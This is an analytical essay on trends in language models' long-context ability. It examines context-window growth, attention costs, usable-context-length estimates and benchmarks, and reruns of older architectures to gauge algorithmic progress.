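Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that averaging over all tokens hides a model's performance on the few that long-context understanding depends on. Their metric, LongPPL, scores a model only on those key tokens. To find them, a separate reference model predicts every token twice, once with the full context and once with only a short stretch of nearby text. A token counts as key if the full context makes it much easier to predict and the reference model then predicts it reasonably well. The second condition removes tokens that stay hard to guess however much text the reference model sees. LongPPL is e raised to the tested model's average loss on the key tokens.

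In one comparison with a set of long-context benchmarks, Fang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and performance, much stronger than for ordinary perplexity. The correlation is negative because a lower LongPPL is better. They also gave key tokens more weight in training and report consistent improvements across benchmarks.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, also from 2024, seems to contradict the idea that only a few tokens matter. It tests three long-context models with 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. When the context doubled, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict in almost all settings, and they always outnumbered the tokens that became harder. The paper concludes that the fall in perplexity comes from many tokens.

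But this is a count, so a rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.501 weighs as much as one from 0.01 to 0.9. Extra text may make many tokens slightly easier to predict by giving a better sense of topic and style, and a few much easier by supplying a particular fact. The first effect could account for much of the fall in average perplexity, while the second is what matters to someone asking questions about a long document. If so, the two findings are compatible, though the count alone can't show how the total gain divides between the two effects.

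Later work found limits to LongPPL. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* uses it on long government reports but skips any example with fewer than ten key tokens, because the score was often unstable on those examples and sometimes extremely large. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses it to compare ways of having a model write out its reasoning. On Gemma-3 4B, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The texts were short, and Fang and colleagues designed LongPPL for long ones, which may explain why its correction for distant context didn't help.

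Replacing perplexity with LongPPL in a trend that starts in 2012 would be difficult. The published scores for old models are averages over all tokens, so a researcher would need to rerun each model to get its loss on the key tokens. Many older models have contexts too short to include the distant text that makes those tokens predictable. The researcher would also need a scaling law for LongPPL to estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one, and some old methods might not match it with any amount of compute.

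## Advertised context windows: growth of about 30 times a year

Developers advertise the context window of nearly every new language model, so its size is easy to track. Epoch AI found that the longest windows had grown by about 30 times a year since mid-2023, based on models released up to June 2025. Since then, the largest developers have mostly stayed at about one million tokens, and windows of more than ten million tokens exist mainly as claims by small companies.

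### Which models count as frontier

Epoch AI took the window sizes of 123 models from a public comparison site and counted a model as frontier if its window was among the ten longest when it came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the frontier windows against their release dates, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor. Release date accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm. Repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples gave a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50 times a year.

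The published table marks 38 models as frontier. Refitting the line to those 38 gives growth of about 26 times a year with the same R² of 0.76, so the headline figure of 30 is probably rounded to one significant figure.

The ten-longest rule is looser at the start of the period than at the end, because the data begin in May 2023 and the first ten models qualified whatever their windows were. Llama 2 counts as frontier in July 2023 with 4,000 tokens, although Claude 2 had offered 100,000 a week earlier. Excluding the five early models with windows of 8,000 tokens or fewer lowers the fitted growth rate from 26 to about 18 times a year.

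By late February 2025, ten models had windows of a million tokens or more. Later models with one-million-token windows, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, therefore don't count as frontier. The only model that qualified after 5 February 2025 is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with an advertised 10 million. If every developer settled at one million, the rule would add no points to the fit, so the line would keep its old slope and not show the plateau.

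The later part of the trend also depends heavily on Google, whose Gemini versions make up nine of the 13 frontier models released from late May 2024 onwards. The resampling treats these nine as independent, though they all reflect one company's decision, so the interval of 10 to 50 is probably too narrow.

### How the rate changes with the endpoints

A rate calculated from two models in the same table can be far above or below 30:

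| First model | Last model | Growth | Months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000 tokens (June 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2 million (May 2024) | 63 times | 11 | about 80 |
| GPT-4, 32,000 (June 2023) | Llama 4 Scout, 10 million (April 2025) | 313 times | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-4, 32,000 (June 2023) | Longest window apart from Scout's, 2 million (June 2025) | 63 times | 24 | 8 |
| PaLM 2-M, 8,000 (May 2023) | Llama 4 Scout, 10 million (April 2025) | 1,250 times | 23 | 44 |
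| Claude 2, 100,000 (July 2023) | Llama 4 Scout, 10 million (April 2025) | 100 times | 21 | 14 |

The three starting models came out within eight weeks of each other, but the growth rate to Llama 4 Scout ranges from 14 to 44 times a year depending on which one is used. Records came in a few large jumps, so the result depends on which jumps fall inside the period. With GPT-4 as the start and Scout excluded, the rate drops from 80 to 8 times a year because no other model had a longer context window than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the following year.

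The fitted line is much steadier. Leaving out Scout lowers its growth rate only from 26 to 23 times a year, because 37 other models remain. But part of that steadiness comes from the ten-longest rule, which also leaves out the many million-token models of 2025.

The context window available to Google's NotebookLM, a tool for questioning one's own documents, grew at a similar rate from an earlier starting point. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on NotebookLM, as saying that the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window in the summer of 2022 and up to 1.5 million in November 2024. That is a thousandfold increase in a little over two years, or growth of about 20 times a year.

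### The largest windows in late 2026

In late October 2026, Llama 4 Scout still had the longest window on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the site where Epoch AI got its window sizes. No other model there exceeded 1.05 million tokens. The three developers with the highest-scoring models, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all offered windows of one million tokens.

The record grew by about 5.5 times a year from GPT-4's 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to that date, if Scout counts. If it doesn't, the record is still Gemini 1.5 Pro's two million tokens, and it grew by about 3.4 times a year. If the record had kept growing by 30 times a year after Scout, it would have reached about two billion tokens by then.

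Some developers now offer smaller context windows than they once did. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, accepts one million tokens for input and output together, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million in 2024. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models* lists xAI's Grok 4.20 at two million tokens, but the Artificial Analysis list shows only 500,000 for the newer Grok 4.7.

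Scout's window is disputed. LM Market Cap lists it as 1.3 million tokens instead of 10 million, perhaps because hosting companies offer no more than that. AI Central's *The million token models* reports that independent tests suggest Scout recalls information less well beyond one million tokens. If Scout's window is counted as 1.3 million, the record among the large developers would still be the two million tokens of Gemini 1.5 Pro, set in May 2024, and would not have grown in two and a half years.

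Several small companies claim more:

| Model | Company | Claimed window |
|---|---|---|
| LTM-2-mini | Magic | 100 million tokens |
| First SubQ model | Subquadratic | 12 million |
| Protea | Refiant AI | 10 million |
| SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | 4 million |

LTM-2-mini tops LLM Reference's *Best Long Context LLMs (2026)* (2026) but is missing from Epoch AI's table and the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Refiant opened Protea to the public in July 2026. TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026) attributes the 10 million-token context window to the company and cites no outside test. Subquadratic launched its first model with a 12 million-token window and aimed for 50 million in the last quarter of 2026, according to daily.dev's *The context window has been shattered*. In December, Subquadratic introduced Savant, with four million.

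Growth has stopped among the largest developers, and whether it has stopped everywhere depends on how much one trusts these claims. Long windows did continue to spread to more models. AI Central counts five leading models that reached one million tokens in a single quarter of early 2026, and LM Market Cap counts 196 models with at least that much. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the windows of leading models would stay around one million tokens during the year, and for the large developers they did.

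### What a longer window costs

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The computation in the rest of the model grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

The second cost is memory. For each token, an attention layer produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much each one matters, and then adds up their values in those proportions. A token's key and value stay the same for the rest of the text, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. The memory they take is

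bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token.

The table applies this to prompts of different lengths. The operation counts use the formula from Kaplan and colleagues for a forward pass, with a width of 8,192.

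| Prompt length | Attention operations | All other operations | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 33 GB |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 330 GB |
| 10 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3,300 GB |

Attention accounts for a small share of the model's operations at 10,000 tokens and about half at 100,000. At a million tokens it takes roughly nine times as many operations as the rest of the model. The stored keys and values then take up 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's parameters need at the same precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so it would take six of them to hold the model and one user's million-token prompt.

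The stored data also slow down the answer, because the model has to read all 330 GB again for every token it writes. Willison notes that under Google's May 2024 prices, customers could store a long prompt and reuse it at half the usual input price, but paid an extra $4.50 per million tokens for every hour of storage.

### Methods that made long windows affordable

Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that grow with the position. A model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens has had no training on the angles for token 30,000, so it predicts badly there. Developers can fix this by dividing every position by eight, so that a text of 32,000 tokens stays within the range of angles used in training, and then training the model a little further. A related method, Dual Chunk Attention, splits the text into chunks and reuses small position numbers. According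 to Willison, Alibaba's Qwen team used it to raise the limit of its Qwen2.5 models from 128,000 tokens to one million.

Extending the position encoding lets a model use a long text but does not reduce the resources needed to process it. At one million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still needs at least 120 GB of memory, and the 14-billion-parameter model needs at least 320 GB.

Sharing keys and values among query heads reduces the memory needed per token. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads in each layer, and each group of eight uses the same keys and values. Without this sharing, known as grouped-query attention, each token would need 2.6 MB instead of 0.33 MB, and a million tokens would need 2.6 TB. DeepSeek-V2, another 2024 model, reduces memory further by reconstructing the keys and values from a compressed form. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048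 for Llama 3.1 70B. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the memory, usually with a small loss of precision.

These changes all leave the quadratic growth in attention operations in place. Sparse attention removes it by comparing each token with only a selection of the others. The simplest version uses nearby tokens plus a few fixed distant ones, which takes little compute but can miss the relevant passage. Newer versions choose the tokens by their content.

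Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a version in which the computation for both choosing the tokens and attending to them grows in proportion to the length. The company reports that it uses 23 times fewer operations per attention layer than ordinary grouped-query attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times fewer at four million. It also reports that Savant starts its answer after 10.28 seconds on a million-token prompt and 45 seconds on a four-million-token prompt. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the input, which is close to proportional, while purely quadratic growth would give 16 times.

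These are the company's own figures, and they cover efficiency better than quality. Subquadratic reports that Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information, but it has no score for a model with ordinary attention at that length. A saving of 575 times at equal accuracy therefore remains unproven. The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* reports that Magic's method is about 1,000 times as efficient as the attention in Llama 3.1 405B for a 100-million-token context, but equal accuracy is unproven for LTM-2-mini too.

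A developer can also split one sequence across many chips. Each chip holds the queries for one stretch of the text, and the chips pass blocks of keys and values around a ring until each stretch has attended to all the earlier ones. The maximum sequence length therefore grows with the number of chips, but the total number of operations stays the same, and the communication adds some work. FlashAttention similarly reduces memory traffic and time but not the number of operations.

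### Chips, spending and product decisions

A developer can lengthen a window without a new method. Chips with twice the memory hold twice as many keys and values, and a company that spends twice as much can give each request twice as many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If attention takes up most of the computation, 2.5 times as much compute per request lengthens a prompt by only about 1.6 times, so more computing power alone can't explain growth of 30 times a year. Developers could still reach long windows by spending much more on the few requests that use them.

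Developers also choose how much of a model's capacity to offer users. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it offered 128,000 tokens in the general release and one million in a limited preview, and it reported research results with 10 million. The yearly growth factor from GPT-4's 32,000 tokens eight months earlier is about 8, 160 or 4,900, depending on which of these three windows is used. Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind held back the 10-million version because it cost too much to run.

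Anthropic also offered less context than its models could accept. In March 2024 it announced, in a passage Willison quotes, that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens but would at first have a window of 200,000, which is the figure in Epoch AI's table. A million-token window became available for Claude Sonnet 4 only in August 2025, at first for customers who had bought at least $400 of credit. The rise from 200,000 to a million therefore reflects a commercial decision at least as much as a technical one.

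Anthropic charged $6 per million input tokens for Sonnet 4 prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, twice the usual rate. By March 2026 it had dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI above 272,000. Cheaper attention could explain the change at Anthropic, but so could cheaper chips, a lower profit margin or pressure from competitors, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

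### Measuring compute at a fixed length

To isolate the effect of better methods, a researcher would fix the context length and the quality and measure how much less compute the task takes over time. For example, the task could be answering questions about million-token documents with 80% accuracy. The researcher would count the operations and memory that models from different years need, or time them all on the same type of chip. The result would then not depend on chip improvements, spending, or decisions to sell a shorter window than the model can handle.

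The result would be a halving time for the compute used to run a model, whereas the eight-month figure from Ho and colleagues is for the compute used to train one. Estimating a trend in training compute would also require data on how much compute it took to train each model on long sequences, which developers rarely publish.

No one appears to have published either trend, although a few existing figures come close. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* compares prices at a fixed length. In June 2026, filling a million-token window cost $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $10.00 with Claude Fable 5, about 71 times as much. But the two models differ greatly in ability, and the comparison covers only one date, so it doesn't give a rate of progress.

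Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* instead holds performance fixed and reports that the price per token fell by more than ten times between April 2023 and March 2025. That price includes chip costs and profit margins, and it isn't a figure for long prompts.

A headline result from November 2026 in the Epoch AI collection separates hardware from other factors a little better. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could come from better serving software, faster memory or better connections between chips, so it isn't a clean measure of algorithmic progress either.

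## Usable context length: how much input a model handles accurately

Epoch AI tracks models' context windows and also estimates their usable context length, the longest input on which a model reaches 80% accuracy. It estimates that Llama 4 Scout has a usable length of 464 tokens, though its context window is 10 million tokens. OpenAI's o3 has a smaller window, 200,000 tokens, but a much longer estimated usable length of about 126,000.

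Epoch AI reports that the usable context length of top models rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025, faster than context windows grew. That figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI fitted the trend and which tests it chose. It also includes gains from models that use extra compute to reason before they answer.

### The two tests behind the measure

Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench as 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for creative writers. Each story comes in several shortened versions that keep the key details, so testers can ask the same question at many lengths, up to 192,000 tokens. To answer, a model must follow the order of events, work out what each character knows and infer what the story only implies.

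*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes the other test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts, such as a poem about tapirs or a riddle about cars. Some requests are repeated word for word. At the end, the model must reproduce one of the texts, such as the second poem about tapirs, preceded by a given string of random characters. A response without the string scores 0, and any other response scores between 0 and 1 depending on how closely it matches the original text.

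Epoch AI used the easiest version of MRCR, in which the conversation contains only two matching requests. A model that finds both texts but cannot determine their order will pick the right one half the time. If a wrong pick scores 0, the model can reach 80% overall by identifying the right text in only 60% of cases and guessing in the rest. With eight matching requests, it would have to identify the right text in 77% of cases.

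### Turning accuracy into a length

For each model and test, Epoch AI fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length:

accuracy = a − s × log₁₀(length)

Here a sets the overall level, and s is the number of percentage points lost each time the input becomes ten times longer. The usable length is where the line crosses 80%:

usable length = 10^((a − 80) / s)

The table applies this to four invented models:

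| Model | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 100,000 | Usable length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 75% | 32,000 |
| B | 100% | 90% | 80% | 100,000 |
| C | 95% | 90% | 85% | 1,000,000 |
| D | 79% | 79% | 79% | none |

Model B is five points more accurate than A at every length, and its usable length is about three times as long. C's accuracy falls more slowly, so five more points would multiply its usable length by ten. Small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in usable length, much as small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Model D's accuracy does not fall as the input grows, but D has no usable length because it never reaches 80%, so the measure reflects general ability as well as the ability to handle long inputs.

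The line for C crosses 80% at a million tokens, even though the longest test had 100,000. Epoch AI also extrapolates for the few models that stay above 80% at the longest Fiction.liveBench length, and warns that these estimates are less reliable. On average, the fitted lines account for 79% of the variation in a model's accuracy.

Epoch AI then averages the lengths from the two tests. A simple average mostly reflects the longer length. For example, 5,000 and 500,000 average to about 250,000. Of the 56 models with any data, 26 had scores on only one test. Epoch AI estimated their missing lengths from the relation between the two tests across models, but that relation is weak (R² = 0.37).

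### Why 128-fold became more than 250-fold

The longest usable length in Epoch AI's table rose 128-fold in a little over eight months, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. That is about half the published 250-fold figure, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats without explaining the difference.

The larger number almost certainly comes from a trend line, which Epoch AI fitted with the same ten-longest rule it used for context windows. When refitted to the 30 frontier entries in the table, the line rises from about 275 tokens to about 71,000 over the same period, a factor of about 260. That is equivalent to growth of about 2,900 times a year, close to Epoch AI's published 3,000.

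The fitted rate is very sensitive to a few entries:

| Calculation | Rise | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all 30 frontier entries | 260 times | 2,900 |
| Same line without the June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115 times | 1,500 |
| Same line without the three shortest entries | 87 times | 600 |
| Longest usable length, September 2024 to June 2025 | 128 times | 1,100 |
| Longest usable length, September 2024 to May 2025 | 21 times | 100 |

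The three shortest usable lengths are 57 tokens for Qwen Turbo, 76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 126 for Ministral 3B. These models count as frontier only because fewer than ten models had scores when they came out. Epoch AI estimates that usable length grows 200 to 20,000 times a year (90% confidence interval) and says the rate is difficult to characterise precisely. It concludes only that usable length is probably growing faster than context windows.

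The June 2025 record also can't be a direct measurement, because Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on a line extended beyond any input that anyone tested. The record of 876,930 tokens is the average of two lengths, which add up to about 1.75 million. If the MRCR length fits within the model's window of about one million tokens, the Fiction.liveBench length must be at least 700,000, more than three times the longest story in that test. If the Fiction.liveBench length is within the tested range, the MRCR length must be longer than the window.

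### Long windows with short usable lengths

Ranking models by window and by usable length gives very different orders:

| Model | Context window | Usable length | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 2 million | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |
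| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |

Llama 4 Scout's context window is 50 times as long as o3's, but its usable length is only about 1/270 as long. *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* (The Decoder) describes Llama 4's window as barely useful for anything beyond simple word searches.

The same models score much higher on other tests. Mai and Attia tested 11 models on inputs of up to 128,000 words (about 170,000 tokens). GPT-4.1 answered 88% of questions correctly when the answer was in one short passage among many irrelevant ones, and 97% of multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels. Either result implies a usable length at least about 70 times Epoch AI's estimate. On MRCR, however, GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.21. Scout scored 85% on the novels, although four-option questions allow some correct guesses, and a model may remember a famous book from training.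 The test replaces the names of main characters to reduce the second problem.

Usable length can also differ greatly between entries that should be almost identical. Epoch AI's table has two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with usable lengths of 122,505 tokens for the experimental release and 13,643 for the preview release. The ninefold gap could come from a change to the model or from differences in testing. If accuracy falls by five points for each tenfold increase in length, as it does for model C, an accuracy difference of less than five points would be enough to produce the gap. The May version's usable length was 25,747 tokens, and the June version's was 34 times as long.

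Some of the differences between models' long-context scores have little to do with length. Mai and Attia found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their long-context ranking and a separate ranking of general ability. Stanford HAI describes research that used a metric intended to separate long-context ability from general ability. When the researchers ranked models by this metric, the model in seventh place on raw scores moved to first.

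### The effect of reasoning before answering

Four models appear in Epoch AI's table both with and without the suffix "8k". Epoch AI doesn't define the suffix, but it probably means a budget of about 8,000 tokens for reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. All four models allow such a budget.

| Model | Without "8k" | With "8k" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,530 | 10,562 | 4.2 |
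| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,341 | 11,250 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,611 | 13,533 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 18,442 | 141,892 | 7.7 |

The usable length therefore depends on the compute spent while answering. With 8,000 tokens of reasoning, a model processes five times as many tokens on a 2,000-token input but only 8% more on a 100,000-token input, though each generated token takes longer than an input token. Perplexity doesn't have this problem, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text.

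Reasoning may explain most of the rise in the record. Every model that set a new record after September 2024, starting with o1 in December, reasons before answering. Among models that answer directly, the longest usable length only about doubled, from 6,855 tokens to 14,693 for Grok-3 in April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 18,442 without the suffix, but it may still have reasoned a little.

It is debatable how much of this gain is algorithmic progress. Training a model to reason usefully is an improvement in method, and a model from 2023 would have gained much less from 8,000 extra tokens. But part of the gain comes from using more compute per answer, and Epoch AI's measure can't separate the two. It also leaves out training compute, so neither 128 nor 260 is a compute saving that can be compared with the eight-month halving time.

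Reasoning also helps on harder long-context tests, but less. On *LongBench v2*, a benchmark of hard questions about long texts, the best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% with longer reasoning. Part of that gap may reflect general differences between the models. Human experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, according to Stanford HAI.

### Finding one sentence and understanding a whole text

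Developers often support claims about long context windows with a test called needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Many models score almost perfectly, partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words and ignore the rest of the document.

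NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching") removes that shortcut. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The two share no useful words, so the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and notice the connection among thousands of irrelevant sentences. Accuracy falls considerably as the text gets longer. However, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact rather than because it missed the sentence.

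RULER, whose tasks Subquadratic used to test Savant, measures more than whether a model can find a single hidden sentence. It has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, following a chain of linked facts, combining information from the whole text, and answering questions. In one task, the model must find the most frequent words in a text. It can't ignore any part of the text, because every paragraph may change the count.

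Accuracy differs even between two RULER tasks with the same kind of input. All 11 models that Mai and Attia tested were 14 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the answer needed facts from two or more passages instead of one. GPT-4.1 dropped from 88% to 70%, so whether it meets an 80% threshold at this length depends on the task.

In *Do long context windows actually work?*, danjcleary explains that RULER defines usable length as the longest input on which a model scores above 85.6%, the score that the small model Llama 2 7B reached at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 stayed above this threshold up to 64,000 tokens and dropped to 81% at 128,000, so its usable length is 64,000 tokens by RULER's threshold but at least 128,000 by Epoch AI's 80%. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above 85.6% up to 128,000 tokens, whereas Epoch AI's tests gave its September 2024 version a usable length of only 6,855 tokens.

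The choice of MRCR version matters even more. Epoch AI notes that on the version with eight matching requests, the June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens, about a hundredth of its published usable length of 876,930 tokens.

Artificial Analysis (2025) tested reasoning across several documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. In August 2025, the leading models were right only about 70% of the time. If Epoch AI had used this test, it would probably have estimated usable lengths below 100,000 tokens for these models. In June 2025, it had estimated nearly 900,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

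Models can also fail on long tasks that fill the context with their own earlier work. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Some models lost large sums well before they had filled their context windows. Users have a similar problem in long conversations when a model puts too much weight on its earlier mistakes, and they often start a new chat to avoid it.

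### Context Rot

Most long-context tests get harder as the text gets longer because there are more events to follow or more similar passages to tell apart. Chroma tried to measure the effect of length alone by keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same while varying the amount of irrelevant text. It used eight lengths and placed the sentence in 11 positions. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, with 194,480 requests in total.

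The irrelevant text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from scientific preprints. For each, the researchers wrote one question and eight possible answer sentences, some worded more like the question than others. At short lengths, the better models found even the least similar sentences. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those sentences than for the similar ones. Since the question and answer were the same at every length, the difficulty of the pair can't explain the fall. The answer's position in the text made no notable difference.

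Another experiment tested the effect of adding misleading sentences to the text. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one misleading sentence gave the best advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

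All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the filler text. This is surprising, because a hidden sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma doesn't know why it happens. So usable length can depend on the order of the filler sentences, which most test designers assume has no effect.

The researchers then tested models on 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning improved both scores but did not close the gap.

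Chroma sells software that finds relevant passages and passes only those to a model, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs work badly. It published its code, so others can check the results. The conversation experiment still favours its product because the 300-token version contains the right passages by design. Real retrieval software sometimes misses them, and the model then cannot answer correctly. It would be fairer to compare the full history with the passages such software actually finds.

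The study is good evidence that accuracy falls as input gets longer, even when the task stays the same. It shows less about how much the fall matters in practice, because it doesn't give usable lengths and its easiest tasks are far simpler than most real work. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Results for models from 2026

By 2026, testers were mostly using a newer version of MRCR with eight matching requests. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models as of March, all with windows of about one million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at the same length, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. With an 80% threshold, all three would have a usable context length below one million tokens, but with a 75% threshold, Opus 4.6 would reach one million.

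Scores then rose quickly. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led with 98.1% on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, according to AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*. In December, AnotherWrapper's *Long Context Leaderboard* listed four more models above 90%, including Gemini 3.7 Flash at 97% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 91.5%. The site collects public scores, which developers may have measured themselves under different conditions.

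If the newer MRCR is about as hard as the eight-request version from 2025, the usable length on this task rose from about 8,000 tokens in June 2025 to at least 512,000 in October 2026. That is at least a 64-fold increase in 16 months, or about 20-fold a year. This is much slower than 3,000-fold a year, but it is a lower bound because the measured length can't exceed the models' million-token windows.

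A model with a near-perfect MRCR score may understand a long text less well than the score suggests. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (March 2026) tests whether models can summarise a novel's plot, describe its world and work out how much time has passed in the story. None of the seven leading models tested had a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. These models were probably from 2025, so later ones may do better.

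Context Arena, the source of Epoch AI's MRCR data, now also reports the area under a model's accuracy curve up to 128,000 tokens. This score uses every tested length and needs neither an 80% threshold nor extrapolation. A model with a steady 79% accuracy, like model D, would score nearly the same as one with a steady 81%, whereas an 80% threshold gives the first no usable length and the second an unlimited one. In June 2026, Context Arena's maintainer Uzar (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning at its maximum setting, ranked second by this score.

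## Rerunning old algorithms: the choice of baseline and model size

The eight-month halving time comes from comparing models that many teams trained on different texts and tested in different ways. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves, on the same text and with the same scoring. In their small experiments, a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute that an LSTM did. When they extended the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 and added other innovations, the total saving came to 6,930 times. Both savings are measured against the same LSTM, and most of the difference between them comes from the amount of compute.

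### Swapping out one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer, replaced parts of it with older versions and retrained it each time. The models had 3.6 million parameters and trained on C4, a filtered collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. The threshold was a loss of 5.3, or a perplexity of about 200. By the 6ND formula, such a run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 operations, several billion times fewer than the largest models of 2024 used.

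| Change from old to new | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Updating the network with AdamW instead of the older rule, SGD | 1.67 times |
| A simpler rescaling rule (RMSNorm instead of layernorm) | 1.09 times |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 times |

These savings don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built an older transformer by undoing four changes at once: the activation function (which shapes each unit's output), the rescaling, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings would give 3.5 times, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, but the combined saving was only about 1.3 times. That figure is uncertain, since it comes from lines fitted through many runs and a comparison of individual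 runs gives 2.7 times.

The LSTM needed 4.69 times as much compute as the older transformer and 6.28 times as much as the modern one. For innovations they could not easily test at this size, Gundlach and colleagues used other people's results, which gave gains of about 3 times from better datasets, 1.6 times from better tokenizers and 2 times from mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. Multiplying these by 6.28 gives a total of about 60 times. The gain of 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues extrapolated is more than 350 times as large as this small-scale total.

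### A saving that grows with compute

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained eight sizes of each design, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 11.2 million for the LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each with equal effort, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

The older and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the modern one reduces the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 6.28 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

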